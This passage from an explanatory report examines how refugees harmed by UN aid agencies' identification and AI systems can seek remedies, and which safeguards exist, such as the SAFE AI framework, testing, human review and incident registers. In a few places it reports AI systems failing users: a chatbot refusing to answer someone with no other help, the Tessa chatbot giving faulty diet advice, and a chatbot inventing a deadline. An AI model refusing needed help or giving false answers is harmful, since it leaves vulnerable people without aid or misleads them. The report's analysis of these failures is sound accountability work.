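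Host governments answer to their own courts, if those courts are independent enough. Kenya's High Court, for example, ordered officials to remove wrongly listed citizens from the refugee register. Governments sometimes also accept liability for the UN's work. According to the United Nations, its development programme and children's fund routinely had host governments agree to handle third-party claims, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. These agreements may give a claimant somebody to sue, but they also make a poorer government pay for the UN's mistakes, even though it may have had little say in how the system worked.

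Selling to an immune agency does not make a company immune. The woman could sue the maker of the reader for negligence. She might also have a claim under product-liability law, but that law covers only certain kinds of damage, and a missed ration probably isn't one of them. The company could argue that its reader worked and that UNHCR chose the threshold and failed to provide a fallback.

Proving otherwise would be difficult because the Convention also protects the UN's documents "wherever located". If the reader's logs belong to UNHCR, a court probably could not force the company to hand them over without the agency's agreement. The agency's immunity can therefore weaken a case against the company, even though the company has no immunity itself.

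### The routes inside the agency

If UNHCR ran the reader, she can turn only to the agency's internal procedures and the bodies that oversee it. The table shows how these generally work, though complaint lines in particular vary between countries.

| Route | Who can start it | Is it independent? | Are results public? | Can it pay her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint desk or phone line | Anyone affected | No | At most as totals | It may replace the food, but seldom pays damages |
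| UNHCR's data controller | The person whose data it is | No | No, she gets a reply | No |
| Data protection officer | Staff or the person affected can raise a concern | In judgment, though the agency employs the officer | Rarely | No, the officer advises and monitors |
| UNHCR's review committee | The same person, after complaining | Partly | UNHCR promises to publish information on decisions | No |
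| Inspector general | Anyone can report misconduct, but the office chooses its audits | Of management, but inside the agency | Many audits, few investigations | No |
| External auditors | The auditors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Governing board | Member governments | Of management, but not of governments | Mostly | It could set up a fund, but hears no individual claims |
| Donors | The donor | Yes, with interests of their own | Varies | No, money they recover normally goes back to them |

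A woman wrongly refused food by an aid agency's identification system has the best chance of a remedy at the distribution point. If an employee scans her iris or checks her old record, she can get her food the same day without a lawyer. A complaint line may get her the food a week later, but by then she is already in debt. If the line tells her to come back next month, she has to seek a remedy for the missed food through a complaint about her data.

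A person harmed by a UNHCR system must first complain to the data controller, who may have approved that system. If she gets no answer or an unsatisfactory one, she can make a "redress request" to the review committee, but only if her complaint concerns her rights to information, access, correction, deletion or objection under UNHCR's 2022 policy.

She can ask UNHCR to correct a bad stored fingerprint, but there may be nothing to correct if the stored print is fine and the fingerprint reader was dirty. UNHCR's policy also restricts harmful decisions made entirely by software and requires the agency to assess risks and notify people of a breach, but these rules are among its operational standards, not the five rights. She can complain to the controller about any of these, but the committee can review the complaint only if she can connect it to one of the five rights.

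If she gets past that obstacle, the High Commissioner appoints the committee's members and has the final say. The possible remedies are information, a copy of her data, a correction, deletion, an end to the processing or a written apology. The policy rules out financial compensation, so she cannot recover the $70 through this process even if everyone agrees that she is right.

She may also wait a long time. The main text of the general policy sets no deadlines for refugees. In a privacy notice for its own personnel, UNHCR (2026) allows 60 days for a reply to the initial complaint and then another 60 days to apply to the committee. If she also waited 60 days for a first reply, about two more monthly distributions would pass in that time. Staff, unlike refugees, can also take some disputes to the UN's employment tribunals.

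It is not entirely clear how well established the committee is. It should have been available to refugees by the end of 2023, but UNHCR's undated web page *Data protection* describes what it will do "once established". The page may be out of date, since the 2026 staff notice explains how to apply and says that the Legal Affairs Service runs the committee's secretariat. It is odd for the agency's lawyers to run the secretariat of a body that reviews claims against the agency, though this does not make the committee biased.

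WFP is harder to assess than UNHCR. The UN Privacy Policy Group's *List of member organizations* names both agencies as endorsing the UN's common data-protection principles. WFP has complaint lines, a central privacy office and an Inspector General, whose office conducts audits that the World Food Programme's *Internal audit and investigations* page describes as objective and independent. Refugees can at least find out what UNHCR's weak procedure offers, but WFP does not seem to have published an equivalent series of appeals with a list of remedies.

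A remedy is also harder to obtain because two agencies divide the work. In many camps, UNHCR keeps the fingerprint records and WFP provides the food. UNHCR can correct the woman's record so that she passes the fingerprint check next month, but it cannot order WFP to replace the food she missed.

Inspectors general, external auditors and donors deal with patterns rather than individual losses. An inspector general can investigate a guard who demanded a bribe, but not a machine error that involved no misconduct. External auditors might discover that a thousand people had the same problem and recommend a second reader at every site. This could help more people than a single award of $70 if the findings become public. The audit of WFP's partnership with Palantir became widely known through a leak. Donors can apply the most pressure, but if they suspend funding, the person who was harmed may lose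 her next ration too.

### Does the UN need this much protection?

The case for immunity is strongest where aid agencies work. Courts there may take orders from the government, or from the armed group that controls the town. If a judge ordered UNHCR to hand over the file in which a refugee explains why she fled, the rule protecting UN documents would let the agency refuse, so immunity protects refugees as well as the organisation. Even where courts are honest, lawsuits in a hundred countries, each with its own rules, could delay an agency's delivery of food.

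But it also leaves the people in the database without an enforceable right. UNHCR writes the rules and decides the appeals. In *Utilising AI and Emerging Technologies in Humanitarian Operations*, a paper in UNHCR's own research series, Gilbert (2025) argues that the rule of law, which includes a way to resolve civil disputes "without prohibitive cost or delay", applies to UN agencies. An apology months later from the organisation that caused the loss falls well short of that standard.

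These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the danger of hostile courts justifies keeping claims out of those courts but not leaving valid claims unpaid. The UN already gives its suppliers binding arbitration without waiving immunity. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) takes the most sensible position, that the American judges were right about Haiti but the UN, having won, ought to offer the victims some process. Alston adds that refusing remedies endangers immunity by giving judges and politicians a reason to restrict it.

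A better objection to compensation is that the money would come from agencies that already cannot feed everyone. But replacing a missed ration mostly means handing over food the agency had already set aside for that family. The extra cost comes from checking claims and covering losses such as the woman's $10 of interest. The agency could limit both by paying small claims quickly at a fixed rate.

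### What could fill the gap

The UN's model agreement for peacekeeping missions provides a better procedure, a standing claims commission with one member chosen by the UN, one by the host government and a chair chosen by both. Its awards are final and binding. The UN reported that, as of 1995, no mission had set one up. UNHCR and WFP could share a similar body for aid, so that people would not have to work out which agency caused the problem. An independent lawyer or someone nominated by refugees should take the host government's seat, because a refugee may be afraid of that government or the claim may concern data it received.

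The body would need to accept claims by phone and in refugees' languages, see the system's logs, order payment and publish its decisions without names. It should also hear claims from many people together, such as 500 families rejected by the same reader, because nobody will bring a case over one ration. Vinck and Pham say that anyone who reviews an AI system's decisions needs to understand the system's limitations and the local context.

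UNHCR could begin improving access to remedies without changing the 1946 Convention. Its data policy allows for a separate method of settling disputes with people who are neither staff nor contractors, and the agency has to review the policy by the end of 2027. It could use that review to allow compensation, set deadlines for refugees' complaints and let the committee hear claims about automated decisions.

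Contracts could also provide a remedy. Under the United Nations' standard clause, nothing in a contract waives its immunity. An agency could replace this with a narrow waiver for claims by affected people up to a fixed amount. But Section 2 refers to waivers in a "particular case", and the *LaVenture* lawsuit raised the question of whether a general waiver in advance would count. Binding arbitration avoids that uncertainty. The agency could also require its supplier to accept direct claims from people whom its product harms, and promise to release the logs they need. Suppliers would probably charge more for this, but the price would then reflect a risk that refugees now bear without compensation.

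Whichever body awards compensation, somebody has to set the money aside in advance. A claimant cannot seize UN property even if the UN waives its immunity from suit, and in Haiti, where payment depended on a later appeal to donors, the appeal fell far short. Insurance already covers people hit by UN vehicles. Agencies could buy similar cover for their registration systems or put a small share of each project's budget into a claims fund.

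## Which safeguards exist, and is there evidence that they work?

People harmed by an aid agency's system seldom get compensation, so preventing harm matters a great deal. Agencies can choose from many safeguards, but there is little evidence of how well they work. The most detailed set, the SAFE AI Framework, is voluntary, and its website lists no results from an agency that has used it. The best evidence comes from a few cases in which someone checked a system's output before anyone relied on it.

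### Deciding not to use it

An agency can avoid a product's failures by not using it or by using a simpler one. The French NGO Solidarités International built a simpler chatbot, SOLIS, for use in Lebanon. According to Pierluigi, de France and Weiss, in *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities*, it rejected generative AI for direct contact with users, and its staff wrote and approved every message. A significant share of users still preferred the bot to human staff on certain topics. However, the bot can't answer questions that nobody anticipated.

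A chatbot's refusal to answer can harm people who have no other help. In *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, a volunteer in Sudan imagined a girl having a seizure when there was no doctor nearby and the journey to one could kill her. The volunteer said asking a chatbot was the quickest option. A more accurate model would not have protected another volunteer from the danger of carrying a phone. He hid his or left it behind when he worked on the front line, because fighters treated having one as a crime.

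McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE AI*, list six reasons to pause, redesign or stop a project if the agency cannot fix them:

- Affected people have no way to challenge the result.
- Nobody is clearly accountable.
- The system reuses data in ways people would not expect.
- It significantly affects people who cannot opt out.
- It replaces essential human judgement.
- The main reason for using it is urgency, cost or pressure from donors.

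UNHCR's compulsory biometric registration in Bangladesh would probably fail this test, because families who refuse lose their food rations. The list is strict enough to be useful, but only if managers are willing to cancel projects they have already announced. A count of the projects that agencies stopped because of the list would be good evidence that it works.

### How the SAFE AI Framework works

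CDAC Network, an alliance that works on communication with people in crises, wrote the framework with the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The British government paid for it. The first public edition came out in May 2026, and CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page lists an August update as the current version.

A team starts by choosing a risk tier. Tier 1 covers internal uses that are easy to reverse, such as summarising notes. The May edition estimates one to two days for the paperwork. Tier 2 covers systems that influence staff decisions and takes one to two weeks. Tier 3 covers anything that directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information, and has no fixed timetable. A team that is unsure should choose the higher tier.

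The help line in the border town would be in Tier 3. Its team would go through four stages:

1. **Define the problem** without mentioning AI, for example "people cannot find out where to renew their papers". The team then asks whether a poster or a staffed phone line would solve it.
2. **Design the system** with affected people, identify the risks and decide what it must never do.
3. **Buy or build it, and test it.** The contract should include a right to audit the system and notice of model changes. Someone outside the project team has to approve the launch.
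4. **Launch and monitor it**, after publishing a "Transparency Card" that records the decisions, risks and people responsible.

Each stage ends with a documented decision on whether to continue. An impact assessment informs these decisions, and the team adds the results to the card.

These steps address real failures. Retesting Tessa after notice of a model change could have caught its diet advice before users saw it. But two weeks looks optimistic for a Tier 2 project at a small NGO, since the work includes a full impact assessment, technical checks and some consultation. McElhinney and colleagues themselves quote a practitioner who says that costs are "usually very high at the beginning".

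Audits and investigations show that agencies often skip impact assessments, even after promising to do them. Only four of the nine WFP country offices in the audit described earlier had done any, and UNHCR did no full assessment before sharing Rohingya data with Bangladesh. These findings do not show whether completed assessments made anyone safer. A better measure would be how often an assessment changed the project.

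For now, organisations using SAFE AI check themselves. CDAC and its partners plan an independent audit service, but it still needs funding.

### Which rules bind the agencies?

The ICRC's written AI policy is strict. *Trying to square the circle* (Devidal, 2024) explains that staff should use AI only when it makes a tangible difference to affected people or to the ICRC's ability to help them. They should avoid it if it erodes the ICRC's physical presence or if effective safeguards are not available. The ICRC also commits to a working complaints process and an alternative for people who cannot or do not want to use AI. Its own Digital Governance Board oversees compliance. But Devidal, an ICRC adviser, calls the policy "aspirational", and when the ICRC began mapping its use of AI, it found that the technology was already deeply embedded in its operations.

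UNHCR's *AI Approach* (2025) sets out the agency's position on responsible AI. On the document's web page, UNHCR calls it a "strategic framework" and promises that people will always oversee the technology. This sounds more like general guidance than a rule that staff could be disciplined for breaking. UNHCR's 2022 data policy is more specific, but it covers only personal data. The distinction between guidance and rules matters because, according to the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), UNHCR aims to use AI to improve the process of deciding who is a refugee and to spot anomalies in registration systems.

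Guidelines from OCHA, the UN's coordination office, set a minimum standard for handling data across its own operations. They put into practice the UN Secretariat's data-protection policy and guidance from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, a forum for the main aid organisations. Because the guidelines cover data rather than AI as such, they would apply to a leaked list of names, but not necessarily to a chatbot that invents a deadline without using anyone's personal data.

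All these bodies mainly police themselves, and a refugee cannot enforce any of the documents in court against a UN agency. McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve argue in *The governance gap in humanitarian AI* that the sector as a whole has no system for governing AI decisions about aid. They want donors to make SAFE AI a condition of funding, including funding for the pooled funds that pass money to local groups. This would give the framework some force, but donors are awkward enforcers because their demands for traceable data create some of the risks.

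### Kakuma and the charge of "participation washing"

In December 2024, CDAC Network and FilmAid Kenya held focus groups with 193 people in Kakuma refugee camp and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls this the first documented effort to involve refugee communities in the design and governance of AI. One participant said, "We need to be involved in decisions because we refugees are the ones affected." The researchers found that organisations had sometimes consulted people there and then ignored them.

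The exercise helped shape the framework, but it was a pilot without a working AI system, so it cannot show that a system becomes safer when refugees help design it.

Supporters of participation have a strong practical argument. McElhinney points out in *Community-in-the-loop* that the "human in the loop" may simply be a technical adviser at headquarters. A camp resident is more likely to know that a dialect word has two meanings, or that the people who most need help lack the right papers. Tech Policy Press's *The democratic deficit in AI humanitarian systems* describes refugees in Uganda's Bidi Bidi settlement who felt compelled to give WFP their biometrics. WFP could have discovered this objection by asking them beforehand.

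There is much less evidence that participation improves results. *The Right to AI (2025)* compares nine participatory projects and credits a humanitarian one, Project Dorian, with speeding up the allocation of resources. But the participants it lists were NGO staff and data scientists, not people receiving aid. *Exploring the perspectives and practices of humanitarian actors*, a study of digital health projects, found that affected people took part in interviews and focus groups but had limited influence. This suggests that agencies have rarely shared power with affected people, but it doesn't show that sharing power fails.

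Critics call consultation "participation washing" when it makes a project look democratic but the people consulted cannot change the project. Vinck and Pham argue that workshops are not enough if outsiders still choose the model, the supplier and the acceptable level of risk. McElhinney and colleagues largely agree, and describe genuine co-design as "really rare" in the sector.

An agency that would have launched its system even if the people it consulted had said no should call the exercise consultation and not claim that the community approved the system. Giving a community a veto is difficult, though, because male camp leaders might block a help line that women want. Approval can also be weak evidence that a system is safe. Practitioners interviewed by Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska for *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* said that people who trust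 an organisation tend to assume its technology is safe. Participation is worth funding, especially while the agency is still defining the problem, but it cannot replace testing.

### How much testing is enough?

Testing with local people can reveal poor translations, unreadable fingerprints and missing local facts. The closest thing to a before-and-after result is the IRC's trial of Signpost's assistant, in which the pass rate rose. The trial had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from testing.

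A small test can easily miss a rare but dangerous error. If a fraction *p* of a chatbot's answers are dangerous and the tests are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers are dangerous, testers would have to check 299 answers and find no dangerous ones. Testing five languages this way would require checking 1,495 answers, which would take about 125 hours at five minutes each. A large agency could do this, but a help line that gives 1,000 answers a day could pass and still give nearly ten dangerous ones daily.

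Test questions also have to resemble the questions people actually ask. McElhinney and colleagues warn that AI systems may perform better in controlled tests than in live use, and that suppliers have reasons to show them at their best. They recommend spot checks after launch.

### A person with the time and authority to overrule

Human oversight can catch errors that testing misses, but only if reviewers have enough time, which depends partly on the match threshold. In the earlier example, a site that registered 1,000 refugees a day got about 1,130 false matches a day. If each took ten minutes to resolve, the site would need 24 people working eight-hour days. With the tighter threshold that gives one false match per hundred searches, one person could resolve the day's ten cases in under two hours.

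The person also needs the authority to correct records. In Kenya, a committee accepted that Sahal Abdi Amin was a citizen, but his name was still in the refugee database more than four years later. Maubert and colleagues found a similar problem at aid organisations, where local staff who collect data often lack the access to correct or delete it.

In Sudan, AI is most attractive in the conditions where its output is hardest to check. One volunteer used Google's Gemini to assess whether shadows would fall on solar panels at a dialysis centre, because he had no measuring tape and doubted he could return. He then took the answer to the engineer, who had already allowed for the problem and said he would address it. This was good oversight, but it depended on having an engineer to ask. Another volunteer warned that people should first learn to do a task themselves, or "instead of it being your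 assistant, you become its assistant". Of the 89 volunteers surveyed, 70.8% agreed that AI output usually needs checking.

Human review can also fail when reviewers have poor information, as it did with the drone images of Lake Charles. An agency can test its reviewers by secretly adding known mistakes to the drafts they check. If it adds 100 bad answers to a month of drafts and reviewers catch 95, they miss about one in 20. Someone must remove the other five before they reach clients. This test costs little and would supply the figure missing from the IRC's account.

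### Fallbacks, monitoring and updates

A fallback without technology protects people whose scan fails, who have no phone or who refuse to use the system. WFP's card-based aid in Chad shows that an agency can run such a fallback on a large scale, though at some risk of fraud. Staff also need practice, which they could get if the agency ran one distribution every few months with the scanners switched off. This would also soon show whether the paper list is out of date.

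Monitoring has caught some problems. It detected the 2021 Red Cross intrusion, but only about ten weeks after it began. At Dekle Beach, researchers checked CLARKE's damage grades and withheld the unreliable ones. This is one of the clearest documented cases of a safeguard working, but it required experts who understood the software.

Under the May edition of SAFE AI, agencies should formally reassess busy or public-facing systems in the upper two tiers at least every three months. For generative AI, people should also read a selection of outputs every month. An update, a new data source or a complaint should trigger an immediate check. WFP's internal auditors conduct audits far less often, so programme staff would have to do most of this work there.

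An agency that is not told when its chatbot is updated can partly protect itself by sending the chatbot the same 200 questions every night and having someone read any answer that changes substantially. This would probably catch a change as large as Tessa's, but it could miss a small decline in accuracy.

### After a failure

Shutting a system down is the surest way to stop it from causing further harm. After NEDA took Tessa down, the chatbot could give no more diet advice. But a shutdown can leave people without help if there is no fallback, for example when a help line's chatbot has replaced its staff. McElhinney and colleagues therefore want agencies to explain the alternative before they withdraw a system.

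Shutting down a system does not undo the decisions it has already made. Maubert and colleagues describe people in Ukraine who applied unsuccessfully for international aid and were then automatically ineligible for national support. They could not appeal or get their details removed from the international database. An agency that withdraws a system needs to trace where the system's results went, correct them and delete the copies it no longer needs.

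Telling people about a failure takes few resources and lets them protect themselves, though the cases described here don't show how much harm it prevents. The agency can only tell them if it learns of the failure itself. Maubert and colleagues found that complaint lines mostly handle problems such as late deliveries and are rarely set up for disputes about data. They held their 12 interviews and two workshops with practitioners rather than aid recipients, so they may have missed other obstacles.

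### A shared record of incidents

SAFE AI tells each organisation to define what counts as an incident before launch, record every incident on its Transparency Card and share what it learns where appropriate. McElhinney and colleagues warn that a long period without recorded incidents may mean nobody is detecting them. But when one agency records an incident on its card, other agencies using the same product are not automatically warned. The sector does not seem to have a shared register of AI incidents. General AI incident databases rely heavily on press reports, so they would miss most failures in a refugee camp.

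American aviation offers a useful model. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator since 1976. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lesson. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days and there was no accident. Aid workers might report more mistakes under similar protection. Maubert and colleagues say NGOs may fear for their reputation or funding if they admit digital failures, so donors would have to promise not to punish honest reports.

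In the United States, medical-device manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the regulator, generally within 30 days. The regulator publishes most reports in a searchable database, so a hospital can find out that a pump it uses has failed elsewhere. A similar rule in aid contracts would have required Cass to tell its other customers about Tessa's faulty answers.

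A humanitarian register could combine aviation and medical reporting methods, with confidential reports from staff and compulsory ones from suppliers. Each report would name the product, version, modification, task and language, but not the refugee or the exact site. An independent organisation should run the register and delay publishing any weakness that an armed group could exploit. Aviation and medical reports don't give a reliable failure rate because many incidents go unreported, but even one report can warn other agencies.

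### Questions for a supplier or donor

An agency should ask for written answers to these questions before it accepts a system, and put the important promises in the contract.

| Ask | Question | Failure it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Which people, languages and conditions did you test, and what was the error rate for each? | The product works for its original customers but not for refugees |
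| Supplier | What can staff do on the spot when the system rejects the right person? | Someone with worn fingerprints goes without food |
| Supplier | Will you announce every update and let us test, delay or reverse it? | A tested chatbot becomes a different product |
| Supplier | Can we switch off new AI features? | AI arrives without anyone assessing it |
| Supplier | Who can see our data, and will you use it for your own products? | Private messages or records reach outsiders |
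| Supplier | Which modifications make us legally responsible? | An NGO unknowingly takes on the maker's duties |
| Supplier | Will you keep the logs and release them after an accident? | Nobody can establish what caused an injury |
| Supplier | Will you tell us about failures at other customers? | The same fault harms people at several agencies |
| Supplier | Can we export our data and rules, and rehearse leaving? | The agency cannot afford to change supplier |
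| Donor | Will you pay for local tests, reviewers, training and repairs for as long as we use it? | Nobody maintains the system or has time to check it |
| Donor | Would totals be enough, or do you really need individual records? | A large database leaks or reaches a government |
| Donor | Will you keep funding us if we report a failure or stop the project? | Staff hide problems or launch an unsafe system |
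| Donor | Will you help pay people whom the system harms? | The injured person bears the cost |
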